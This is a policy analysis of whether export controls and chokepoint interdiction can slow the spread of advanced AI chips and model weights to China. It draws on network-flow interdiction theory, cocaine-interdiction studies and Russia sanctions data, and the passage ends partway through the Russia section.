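# Can interdicting chokepoints slow the spread of advanced AI chips and model weights?

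## AI chips, model weights and the rules that restrict them

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before they send the most advanced AI chips to China. An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The US government has also restricted the machines that make such chips, and it has twice moved to restrict AI models themselves. Laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad are called export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

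The controls are a form of interdiction, which means blocking or degrading the routes or inputs an adversary depends on rather than defeating the adversary directly. They aim to limit proliferation, the spread of a capability to more states, firms or groups. Interdiction looks promising for AI because very few companies can make the chips, and only one company can carry out some stages of production.

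### What an AI chip does

Most of the arithmetic inside a large AI model is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying rows of numbers by columns of other numbers and adding up the results. Most of these small sums do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units can do many at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs) already had that layout because drawing an image also requires repeating one calculation for a huge number of pixels. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia then adapted the design for AI. In 2017 it added circuits that each multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third, doing 64 multiply-and-add operations in one tick of the chip's clock.

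A processor has to wait when its data arrives late, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor and linked to it by a very wide connection. Memory has still improved more slowly than processing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double.

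One chip cannot train a large model in any reasonable time. Nvidia's H100, its flagship of 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that peak rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would take a single H100 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years. Ten thousand H100s would take about twelve days, and longer in practice, because chips spend a good deal of time waiting for data from memory or from each other. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and GPT-4, released in 2023, on a reported 25,000 newer ones. OpenAI has since planned a site with 400,000 chips of a much newer generation.

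Running a trained model takes far less computation per answer than training it, but a large model does not fit on one chip. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, consists of 2.8 trillion learned numbers, according to the developer's figure cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per number, that is 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs 35 H100s. Storing each number in half a byte, which is now common, reduces this to 18. A company with millions of users needs many copies.

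Because chips differ so much in power, analysts often count compute (computing capacity) in H100-equivalents. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

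The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100, so it counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, but Epoch AI lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. Twenty H200s could therefore hold the copy of Kimi K3 that needs 35 H100s.

### From blueprint to data centre

The supply chain starts with chip designers, mainly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and, in China, Huawei. Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Some designers share the work. Google, for example, draws up the overall architecture of its chips, and the American company Broadcom turns it into a physical design and places the orders. A new design takes a year or longer. Engineers tailor each design to one manufacturing process, using specifications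 that the factory supplies, as Grunewald and Phenicie explain. A designer that loses access to its factory therefore cannot send the same files to another one.

The factory, or fab, builds the circuit layer by layer on a thin silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it (lithography), and etch away the material that the developed pattern leaves bare. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use it. One of these machines, in an Intel plant, weighs 165 tons.

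A company needs more than such a machine to produce AI chips. Fabrication involves hundreds of steps, and contamination or a small misalignment at any of them can ruin the product. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all the world's leading AI chips. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Huawei is the only big designer that lost full access to TSMC under US controls, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips. By Epoch AI's count, these were roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

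SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most HBM. They stack memory chips and connect them with wires that run vertically through the silicon. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on how many AI chips the industry could make.

The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which also does the packaging. TSMC places the processor and memory side by side on a slice of silicon that carries signals between them, then encloses everything as one unit. An H100 has six stacks around one processor, though most versions use only five. Packaging once served to protect the chip from damage, but it now also determines how fast the processor can reach its memory. A country that has processors and HBM but no advanced packaging therefore still lacks a working AI chip.

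More companies handle the chips after packaging. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but Dell, Supermicro and other firms assemble most of them, often with eight GPUs in each. Nvidia's more recent Blackwell chips go mainly into racks of 72. The servers go into data centres, where cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave rent out access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI developers, rent most of their compute this way, so a company can train one of the world's best models without owning the chips.

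### Model weights

A model consists of an architecture, which is the arrangement of its mathematical operations, and weights, which are the numbers those operations use. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is nearly meaningless. During training, an algorithm feeds in data, scores the output and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating these steps an enormous number of times.

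A model's weights contain what its developer paid for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says weights are so valuable because architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, which may be much easier than training new weights. Yet the weights are only a file, and the 2,800 gigabytes in the earlier example fit on a hard drive that anyone can buy. Whoever has the file and enough chips can run the model.

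Some developers publish that file for anyone to download, and their models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, are called open-weight models. Others keep the file private, and their models are called closed. Someone who uses a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, sends a request over the internet to computers that the company controls and gets back only the answer. The company can therefore turn a customer away or switch the model off for everybody. Moonshot cannot stop someone who has already downloaded Kimi K3 from using it.

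### The rules since 2022

The main US measures, in order:

- October 2022: BIS began to require a licence for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of certain machines for making advanced chips.
- October 2023: In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency revised the performance limits and extended the chip controls to more countries.
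- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models.
- April 2025: The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and partly relented later that year.
- May 2025: The Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule, which by its account in Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) would have "stifled American innovation".
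- January 2026: In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell the H200 and similar chips to China, and began to judge applications case by case, with conditions.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before it provided its two most advanced models to any foreign person, and Anthropic, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, withdrew them worldwide.
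- 19 November 2026: BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies, a rule set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

For a year and a half after May 2025, the Diffusion Rule stayed on the books but BIS declined to enforce it, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, only in November 2026, according to lawyers at Morrison Foerster.

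The chip rules depend heavily on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second at its peak, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, the flagship before the H100, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence only if its TPP reached 4,800 and it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the processors of the A100 and H100 basically unchanged, slowed their connections to other chips, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800.

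BIS extended its controls to both chips in the 2023 revision. Under the later limits that Del Sozzo and colleagues describe, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled, however slow its connections. For the H20, its next product for China, Nvidia had to reduce arithmetic speed instead of connection speed.

How much this limits a Chinese buyer depends on which chip BIS will license. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the TPP of the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States with that of the best one Nvidia could export. The difference was 23.6-fold when the exportable chip was the H20 and 3.54-fold when it was the H200. These ratios compare single chips, and a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it can get and power them.

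### What the controls are for

Officials have described the purpose of the controls in more than one way. In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the purpose as "preventing or limiting" the further development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, and argued that China wanted advanced AI models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The Diffusion Rule describes the same policy more strictly, stating that the 2022 controls aimed to prevent certain foreign military and intelligence services from gaining the ability to develop advanced AI on their own.

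By January 2026 the emphasis had moved to keeping America's technological lead, which allows good chips to be sold to China as long as Americans have better ones and enough of them. In the November 2026 announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials focused on enforcement and wanted to stop buyers from getting around the existing limits by renting remote access. Morrison Foerster describe the rules since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier models (the most capable of the day), for civilian as well as military use.

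Limiting and preventing are different aims, though these documents treat them as much the same, and one outcome can achieve the first but not the second. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model in June 2027 that it would have trained in June 2026 with free access to Nvidia's chips. The controls have failed to prevent China from developing the model, but they have slowed it down by a year. The debate is then about the benefits and drawbacks of that delay.

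The historical record suggests that it is hard to prevent a technology from spreading. Del Sozzo and colleagues point to Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery and know-how during the first industrial revolution. Rival industries in the United States and continental Europe acquired the technology anyway, and Britain abolished the restrictions in the middle of the nineteenth century. This example doesn't show whether the restrictions delayed those rivals, or by how long.

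## What counts as a chokepoint: networks, capacities and cuts

A licence rule at one stage of the chip supply chain holds China back only if the chips cannot reach China another way. Mathematicians have studied such problems as flows through networks since the 1950s. Their definitions help separate a real chokepoint from a stage that only looks important, and their models show how wrong a forecast can be when the other side responds.

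### Flows and cuts

A flow network consists of nodes, which stand for places or firms, and links that carry goods between them. One node is the supplier and another is the user. Each link has a capacity, the most it can carry in a given period. A flow assigns an amount to every link so that no link carries more than its capacity and every node between the supplier and the user sends on exactly as much as it receives.

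A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the supplier from the user. Each way of dividing the nodes into two groups, with the supplier in the first and the user in the second, gives a cut made up of all the links that lead from the first group to the second. The cut's capacity is the sum of the capacities of its links, and the minimum cut is the one with the smallest capacity.

Whatever reaches the user must cross from the first group to the second somewhere, so the total flow can never exceed the capacity of any cut. The max-flow min-cut theorem, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in the 1950s, adds that the best flow reaches this limit. The most a network can deliver equals the capacity of its minimum cut:

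max v(f) = min Σ u(i, j)

Here v(f) is the amount that a flow f delivers, and u(i, j) is the capacity of the link from node i to node j. The maximum is over all flows that obey the two rules, the minimum is over all cuts, and the sum is over the links in the cut.

The proof starts with a flow that nobody can increase. We mark the supplier, and then every node to which it could still get one more unit, either through links with spare capacity or by diverting goods already on their way elsewhere. The user must be unmarked, because otherwise the flow could increase. Every link from a marked node to an unmarked one must be full, and nothing can flow from an unmarked node to a marked one, because otherwise the unmarked node would be marked too. These full links form a cut whose capacity equals the flow.

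Ford and Fulkerson got the maximum flow problem from Ted Harris, a mathematician, and Frank Ross, a retired general who had headed the US Army's Transportation Corps in Europe. Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*, describes the secret report that Harris and Ross wrote in 1955 at RAND, a research institute, for the US Air Force. The Pentagon declassified it in 1999 at Schrijver's request. Harris and Ross wanted the minimum cut because they were working out how to interdict the Soviet railways from the air, whereas Ford and Fulkerson had presented the task as finding the largest flow.

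They treated each railway district as a node, which gave a network of 44 nodes and 105 links, and took their data from CIA reports. Then they pushed as much traffic through the network as it would take and sent the excess back wherever trains piled up. This procedure does not always find the largest flow, but in this case it gave a flow of 163,000 tons from the Soviet Union to Poland, Czechoslovakia, Austria and East Germany, along with a cut of the same size, which their map labels "The bottleneck". Because the two numbers match, no larger flow and no smaller cut can exist.

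Harris and Ross also criticised how railway specialists usually did such work. Most saw a network as a set of separate through lines. Harris and Ross warned that even if bombers cut every one of those lines, traffic might still get through on a route pieced together from the surviving parts.

### A game with a budget

An air force may not be able to hit every link in a cut. The interdiction problem therefore gives the interdictor a budget, and it becomes a game with two moves. First the interdictor closes some links. Then the operator of the network, who can see which links are left, sends as much as it still can. The interdictor has to choose with that reply in mind. Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, write this as

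min over x of (max over y of the total flow), with Σ r_k x_k ≤ R and 0 ≤ y_k ≤ u_k(1 − x_k)

Link k has capacity u_k, and closing it uses r_k of the interdictor's budget R. The operator sends an amount y_k along the link. The interdictor sets x_k to 1 to close the link and to 0 to leave it open, so the last condition reduces the capacity of a closed link to zero.

The budget can change which target is best. Cormican (1995), in *Computational Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Network Interdiction Problems*, imagines cocaine moving from Colombia to Miami along two routes, 10 kilograms a month through Nicaragua and 20 through Jamaica and Nassau. If the police can close only one route and both cost the same to close, they should choose the Jamaican one. But if closing that route costs $3 million, closing the Nicaraguan one costs $1 million and the budget is $2 million, they can close only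 the Nicaraguan route and stop 10 kilograms a month.

Richard Wollmer published the first solution in 1964. As Cormican explains it, the method works for a network that can be drawn on a flat map without links crossing. Wollmer turned each region between links into a node of a second network. Each step from one region to the next crosses a link, and its length is that link's capacity. A cut in the original network is then a path through the second one, and the minimum cut is the shortest path. An interdictor who can close three links may set the lengths of any three steps to zero before looking for the shortest path. The method is fast, but it assumes that every link takes the same resources to close. In 1993 Kevin Wood, building on work by a student, Robert Steinrauf, restated the problem as a set of linear conditions with yes-or-no variables. That version handles networks of any shape,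 links that take different amounts of resources to close, and several suppliers or users.

Wood also proved that the problem is NP-complete, even when every link takes the same resources to close. No known method solves every problem in this class without the computing time exploding as the problem grows. Matuschke (2025) points out in *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction* that a planner can try every combination if the number of closures is fixed in advance. But there are about 97 million ways to close five of Harris and Ross's 105 links, and about 29 trillion ways to close ten. Approximate answers are also hard to guarantee. The algorithm in Chestnut and Zenklusen's *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction* (2015) guarantees only that the remaining flow is at most 2(n − 1) times the lowest achievable, where n is the number of nodes,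 or 86 times for a network of 44 nodes.

These are worst cases, and planners often do much better. Cormican, for example, solved a test network with 6,280 links. The upper stages of the AI chip industry contain so few firms that anyone can check the combinations by hand. The difficulty matters more in resale, where hundreds of small firms can trade with one another.

### An example with two hubs

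Suppose a supplier can reach a buyer directly or through two trading hubs, M and G.

| Route | Can receive | Can forward | Carries at first | Carries after the direct route closes and the hubs expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Hub M | 40 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| Hub G | 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | | | 100 | 70 |

The minimum cut consists of the direct route and the two forwarding links, with a total capacity of 60 + 25 + 15 = 100 units. An interdictor who can close only one link should close the direct route. In the model, this reduces the flow to 40 units, a 60% reduction.

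Then the hubs hire staff and charter planes until they can forward everything they receive. M now passes on 40 units and G 30, so 70 reach the buyer, a reduction of only 30%. The planner's figures were right on the day of the closure, but the hubs had little forwarding capacity then only because nobody had been paying them to build more.

Now add a port with a capacity of 120 units that all three routes must pass through just before they reach the buyer. Closing the port stops the whole flow, however much the hubs expand. But someone looking for the bottleneck would ignore it, because only 100 units arrive at first, so the port has spare capacity and is not part of the minimum cut.

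So the tightest point in a network may not be the best point to close. To find the way of stopping all flow that takes the least effort, a planner can use the same theorem but replace each link's capacity with the effort needed to close it. If every link takes the same effort, closing the port is the better option, because it takes one action and the cut through the hubs takes three.

### Inspectors who hide

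In the game above, the operator sees the closures and then reacts. Customs officers, however, can often check only a few places, and smugglers do not know which. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) models one smuggler crossing a network while one inspector watches a single link. Each link has a known chance of detection if the inspector is there. Both sides do best to choose at random, the smuggler among routes and the inspector among links, with carefully chosen probabilities.

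Say an inspector catches 80% of the shipments that pass through M when watching M, but only 40% of those that pass through G when watching G. An inspector who always stands at M catches nothing, because the smuggler uses G. The best plan is to be at M one day in three and at G two days in three. The chance of detection is then about 27% on either route (0.8 × 1/3 and 0.4 × 2/3), so the smuggler gains nothing by switching. The inspector spends more time at G, where detection is harder, because the smuggler would otherwise favour it.

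Washburn and Wood showed that ordinary network-flow methods can compute these odds quickly even when the number of possible paths is very large. Not every game involving chance can be solved this quickly. Matuschke studied one in which the interdictor closes links at random and the operator, knowing the odds, divides a flow among the paths. This problem is easy when the interdictor closes one link but NP-hard when it closes two.

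### Busy links, big suppliers and true cuts

A chokepoint is a link, or a small set of links, that all or nearly all supply must pass through. The test is to remove it, let the other links expand as much as they can in the period that matters, and see how much supply still arrives. In the example, the port passes this test. The direct route fails because 70% of the original flow still arrived without it, even though it was the busiest link and carried 60% of the traffic.

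It is harder to judge whether a dominant supplier counts as a chokepoint. The sanctions expert Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2026, argues that control of a chokepoint takes a near monopoly, not just market leadership. His examples are the dollar, which is part of nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions, China's refining of roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, and Nvidia's share of more than 85% of the market for AI chips.

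The arithmetic supports a high threshold. If a supplier with 60% of a market stops selling, its rivals have to increase their output to two and a half times its previous level to fill the gap. If the supplier had 85%, they have to increase it to almost seven times. But market share doesn't measure how fast rivals can grow, and it depends on what is counted. Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia, over 66%, is much lower than Fishman's. It measures computing capacity in use, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

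For a Chinese buyer, the cut is the whole group of American chip designers, so Nvidia's own share matters less. AMD, Google and Amazon are also American companies subject to US export law, and a buyer who cannot get Nvidia's best chips cannot simply order theirs. The main way around the cut is to buy from China's own designers, above all Huawei.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) centres on who has authority over a node. It starts from the finding that large economic networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than other nodes. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut adversaries off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or collect information about what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

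Besides authority over the hub, a state needs domestic institutions that let it give the order. Farrell and Newman compare the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers with the internet. In finance, the United States and its allies, when they agree, can both watch the network's users and exclude them. On the internet, the United States can make companies hand over information, but in 2019 it had no domestic institutions that could require them to shut another country out. For AI chips it has such an institution in BIS, which also learns from licence applications who wants to buy.

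### The AI supply chain as a network

Every AI chip has to pass through the same stages, so we model the stages as a network connected in series. Within a stage, firms that could replace one another are connected in parallel. A stage is a good place to cut the network if it has few such firms and a new one would take years to enter. The ranking below assumes a supplier group led by the United States and a buyer in China.

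| Stage | Who must cooperate to close it | What stays open to China | Strength as a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | One company, ASML | Older lithography machines | Strongest |
| Fabrication of leading chips | One company, TSMC | Huawei's separate manufacturing chain | Strong against Chinese designers, weak against resale |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies in two countries | Stocks and new Chinese producers | Strong while all three comply |
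| Data centres | Cloud companies in many countries | Operators not yet covered, and China's own sites | Weak |
| Server assembly and resale | A large and changing set of firms | Any firm that is still willing | Weakest |

ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, is the closest thing to the port in the example. It has few customers, and its machines are too large to resell secretly. But it is a true cut only for chipmaking that uses EUV. A factory can still print fairly fine patterns with older deep-ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slower and produces more faulty chips. Denying China EUV machines therefore reduces the number and quality of the AI chips it can make, but does not stop production.

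TSMC looks just as strong a chokepoint, but no American official wants to close it. They want chips to flow to most of the world and to stop only those that would end up in China. Every leading chip passes through TSMC, but nobody there can know where an Nvidia chip will be two years after it leaves the factory. TSMC can refuse an order from Huawei, but it can do little about a server that changes hands three times after an approved buyer has paid for it, because that diversion happens downstream of the cut.

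None of the three main HBM makers is a chokepoint alone, but together they nearly are, if Seoul and Washington agree. HBM has also been in short supply, and the shortage helps an interdictor while it lasts. When all the producers are at full capacity and one stops selling to China, the others can replace its sales only by taking memory away from other customers. Once they have spare capacity, a single producer that keeps selling to China could undo the cut.

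Resale is at the other end, where many firms assemble servers and distributors in dozens of countries can sell them on. Closing a distributor requires an investigation, but someone can open a replacement with little more than a company registration and a bank account. Smugglers depend on this stage, and interdiction here is more like random inspection than cutting a link.

Data centres are less concentrated for this purpose than they seem. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. That would meet Fishman's standard if one of the two were not China. Outside China, a Chinese company refused by one cloud provider can try another in a different country. The BIS rule of November 2026 works around this by requiring the licence for the chips that go into such a data centre, which moves the control up the supply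 chain to a stage where the United States has more authority.

### Time, adaptation and copying

In the basic game, the interdictor strikes once, the operator reroutes through the remaining links, and the game ends. The capacities never change. Cormican recognised these limits in 1995 and left the effect of time in a long campaign and the rebuilding of links after a successful strike to later researchers. *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) covers more recent work on games with several rounds, chance and incomplete information.

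One line of that work lets the operator build new links. Kosmas, Sharkey and colleagues (2020), in *Interdicting Restructuring Networks with Applications in Illicit Trafficking*, added a step between the two moves, in which people who have lost a partner may look for another. They proved that a new link raises the flow only if it crosses the minimum cut and leads to a node from which more goods can reach the user. Similarly, in the hub example, the buyer would get nothing extra if M doubled what it could receive but still forwarded 25 units.

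City drug networks tend to have their minimum cut between dealers and users. Both are easy to replace, so arresting them is likely to lead to new links that restore the flow. According to *A Transdisciplinary Approach for Generating Synthetic but Realistic Domestic Sex Trafficking Networks* (2022), law enforcement policy has typically recommended targets like these.

Kosmas and colleagues tested their model on five computer-generated drug networks, each with six tiers and 200 users. They compared police plans that ignored how traffickers would react with plans that allowed for it. Drug flow rebounded under both, but allowing for the reaction cut the rebound by more than half in most cases. The rebound was largest when the network could recruit outsiders. In one version, spending more on a plan that ignored the reaction left a larger final flow than spending less, because the extra arrests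 made better replacements available.

An arrest could even push the flow above its starting level. If a dealer has more to sell than the regular customers will take and the police remove one small customer, the dealer might look for a replacement and find a bigger customer whose own supplier was running short. This result assumes that people look for new partners only after they lose one. A dealer who was always looking would have found the bigger customer anyway. The networks are also artificial, so the numbers are no guide to real drug markets, let alone to chips. The warning about easily replaced targets still applies to chip resellers, because a new reseller costs so little to set up.

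New links also take time to build. *Multi-Period Max Flow Network Interdiction with Restructuring* (2022) divides the game into periods and lets a new link carry goods only from a later period. This matters for chips because the stages of the supply chain work at very different speeds. A reseller might be replaced in weeks, but a new factory takes years. Interdiction at the upper stages is also slow to take effect. If ASML stops selling machines to a factory, the factory keeps the ones it has, and its output suffers only as it fails to expand or runs out of parts and service. When planners aim to delay a programme by some number of months, they use a separate family of models that measure delay instead of the quantity of goods moved.

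Model weights violate a more basic assumption of the framework, that every node in a flow network sends on exactly as much as it receives. Stopping 99 chips out of 100 leaves the buyer with one chip, but stopping 99 copies of a file out of 100 achieves almost nothing, because anyone who receives the remaining copy can make more. Stopping the spread of weights therefore depends on whether any path remains open, and not on how much each path can carry.

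## Rerouting: what traffic does when a path is closed

Rerouting means sending the same good by another path after one closes. In the earlier example, expanding the two hubs halved the effect of closing the direct route. Two campaigns give the best evidence on whether real traffic reroutes this way. American agencies have tried for decades to stop cocaine at sea and in the air, and since February 2022 a large group of countries has tried to keep chips and other military goods from Russia.

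### Three measures of interdiction

Agencies tend to report what they seize. That number is easy to confuse with two others that matter more:

- The share seized is the fraction of all shipments that the authorities take.
- The fall in deliveries is how much less reaches the user than would have arrived without interdiction.
- The rise in delivered cost is how much more it takes to get one unit to the user.

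If the authorities seize a share s of all units shipped, a sender who wants D units to arrive has to ship D/(1 − s). At a seizure rate of 20%, the sender has to ship 125 units to deliver 100. If a unit costs p to buy at the source and t to move, each delivered unit costs (p + t)/(1 − s). If the user will pay that much, deliveries need not fall.

Suppose a smuggler buys a kilogram of some drug for $5,000, moves it along a coast for $1,000 and loses 10% of shipments. Each delivered kilogram costs $6,000/0.9, or about $6,667. Patrols then raise losses on the coast to 50%, which would raise the cost to $12,000. An inland road costs $4,000 a kilogram but loses only 10%, so the smuggler switches to it and pays $9,000/0.9, or $10,000, per delivered kilogram. The share seized returns to 10%, and if buyers accept the new price, deliveries do not fall either. But the patrols have raised the delivered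 cost by half, which the seizure figures do not show.

In the 1980s, drug seizures were a misleading measure of whether interdiction was working, both when they rose and when they fell. *Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988), a RAND study for the Pentagon, reports that US cocaine seizures rose from under 2 tonnes in 1981 to over 25 tonnes in 1985, while official estimates of cocaine imports rose by 150% and the import price fell sharply. Marijuana seizures halved, from 4,000 tonnes to 2,000, while estimated imports stayed about level. Patrols at sea seem to have shifted the trade from Colombian marijuana to Mexican and American supplies, so the drop in seizures was partly a sign that the patrols had worked.

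Reuter and colleagues judged interdiction by the gap between a drug's price in the exporting country and its price on arrival in the United States. They compared interdiction to a tax that the government collects by seizing goods and imprisoning people instead of taking money.

### Why seizures cost cocaine smugglers so little

The RAND team simulated smugglers bringing in a fixed quantity of cocaine as cheaply as possible over eleven routes. The smugglers learned each route's risk from experience and paid their pilots and crews more as it rose. When the authorities raised the interception rate from 20% to 50% on five of the routes, seizures rose by 58% and total smuggling costs by 38%, but the cost of getting cocaine to the final user rose by only about 4%. With ten of the eleven routes at 50%, that cost still rose by less than 10%.

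Reuter and colleagues had to guess many of the inputs, but the result depends mainly on the fact that smuggling costs and profits made up only about 10% of cocaine's final price. Dealers added most of the rest inside the United States as they divided and resold the drug, and border seizures do not directly affect that part of the price.

The table compares a good like this with one whose cost comes mostly before the border. Without seizures, both have a final price of 100. Buying the good and moving it to the user's country accounts for 10 of that 100 for the drug and 90 for the server.

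| Share seized | Units shipped per 100 delivered | Final price of the drug | Final price of the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 125 | 102.5 | 122.5 |
| 25% | 133 | 103.3 | 130 |
| 50% | 200 | 110 | 190 |

The drug column slightly understates how much seizures raise the retail price. Dealers who hold more expensive stock tie up more money and attract more thieves, so the RAND study assumed that each extra dollar at the border adds two dollars to the retail price. On that assumption, a 50% seizure rate would raise the drug's price to 120, still far below the server's 190.

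### Following the traffic

Dealers and officials have long said that a crackdown in one place just moves drugs to another. This is hard to prove because police crack down where they expect trouble, so trafficking and enforcement tend to rise together whichever causes the other. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) got around this problem by using close elections. The National Action Party (PAN) led Mexico's campaign against traffickers, and its mayors tended to bring crackdowns. Where a PAN candidate narrowly won or lost, chance largely decided whether the town got a crackdown.

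Dell built a network from Mexico's roads and assumed that traffickers take the shortest route from each drug-producing municipality to the US border or a major port, avoiding any municipality that PAN had narrowly won. Dell redrew the routes each time a new PAN mayor took office, and then checked the predictions against confidential records of drug seizures in about 1,900 other municipalities.

When a municipality gained a predicted route, the chance of a seizure there in a given month rose from 5.4% to 7%, and the value of drugs seized rose by about 18%. Cocaine seizures in the same places did not change, which suggests that stricter policing was not the cause. Cocaine enters Mexico elsewhere and mostly follows different routes, but stricter policing should have caught more of it too. The pattern also held when Dell excluded municipalities next to a crackdown, and it almost never appeared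 when Dell assigned the PAN victories at random. It was weaker over a longer set of elections, where the effect on the value seized was not statistically significant.

Dell used drug seizures to show where traffic goes, and seizures are a fairly good guide to this if enforcement stays constant. They cannot show how much of the original traffic moved and how much stopped, and Dell did not try to estimate that share. Some of the killing moved with the traffic, and the monthly chance of a drug-related homicide rose from 4.8% to 6.2% in places that gained a route.

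Dell also cites an estimate that a 10% rise in the price of cocaine reduces demand by about 5%. By that estimate, the 4% price increase in RAND's simulation would reduce consumption by about 2%. RAND's own figure, from a version of the simulation that let users respond to prices and export prices respond to demand, was 15%, which looks much too high.

In *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) simulated the same contest in Central America over many rounds. Their model includes two trafficking organisations, the local groups that move their cocaine, and one interdiction force. Each month the force patrols the routes where it expects to seize the most, based on past seizures. A trafficking organisation opens new transfer points when it loses more than it can tolerate, and otherwise closes its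 riskiest ones to save money.

When the researchers gave the force more patrols, it seized more cocaine by weight, but the total value of the seizures did not rise significantly above the baseline and the number of active transfer points did not fall. Cocaine gains value as it moves north. In the model, a kilogram costs $4,500 in Panama and about twice that 1,000 kilometres further on, so traffickers would rather lose a big load early than a small one late. An agency with a target in tonnes would have met it more easily without costing the traffickers significantly more.

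In another version, the local groups chose their own buyers and nobody planned across the network. Traffic then did not move into remote areas such as the Darién in Panama, where real traffickers did go, because no single step in that direction was profitable for a local group. Rerouting on this scale apparently needs someone who can see the whole network and direct shipments through it.

Magliocca and colleagues conclude that cocaine trafficking is as widespread as it is because of interdiction. The area that traffickers use between South America and the United States grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles between 1996 and 2017. But their model takes the total amount of cocaine entering the region from official estimates, so it can't show how more or fewer patrols would have changed that amount. The authorities have never seized more than 25% of the estimated flow. As the table shows,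 a sender can make up for a 25% loss by shipping a third more.

### Russia's imports since 2022

Customs officers seize few goods under sanctions, because enforcement consists mostly of getting companies to refuse to sell. Trade statistics, however, give a fair idea of deliveries and prices.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others banned exports to Russia of a wide range of goods. They gave priority to 50 types that Russia needs for weapons, from integrated circuits to ball bearings. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, follows these goods (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026). Russia's imports of them fell to well under half their pre-war average within months, then partly recovered by late 2022, mainly through China. The July 2026 edition (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) still shows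 the value of these imports down by more than half over an extended period. China's share of them has risen from 25–30% before the war to at least 75%.

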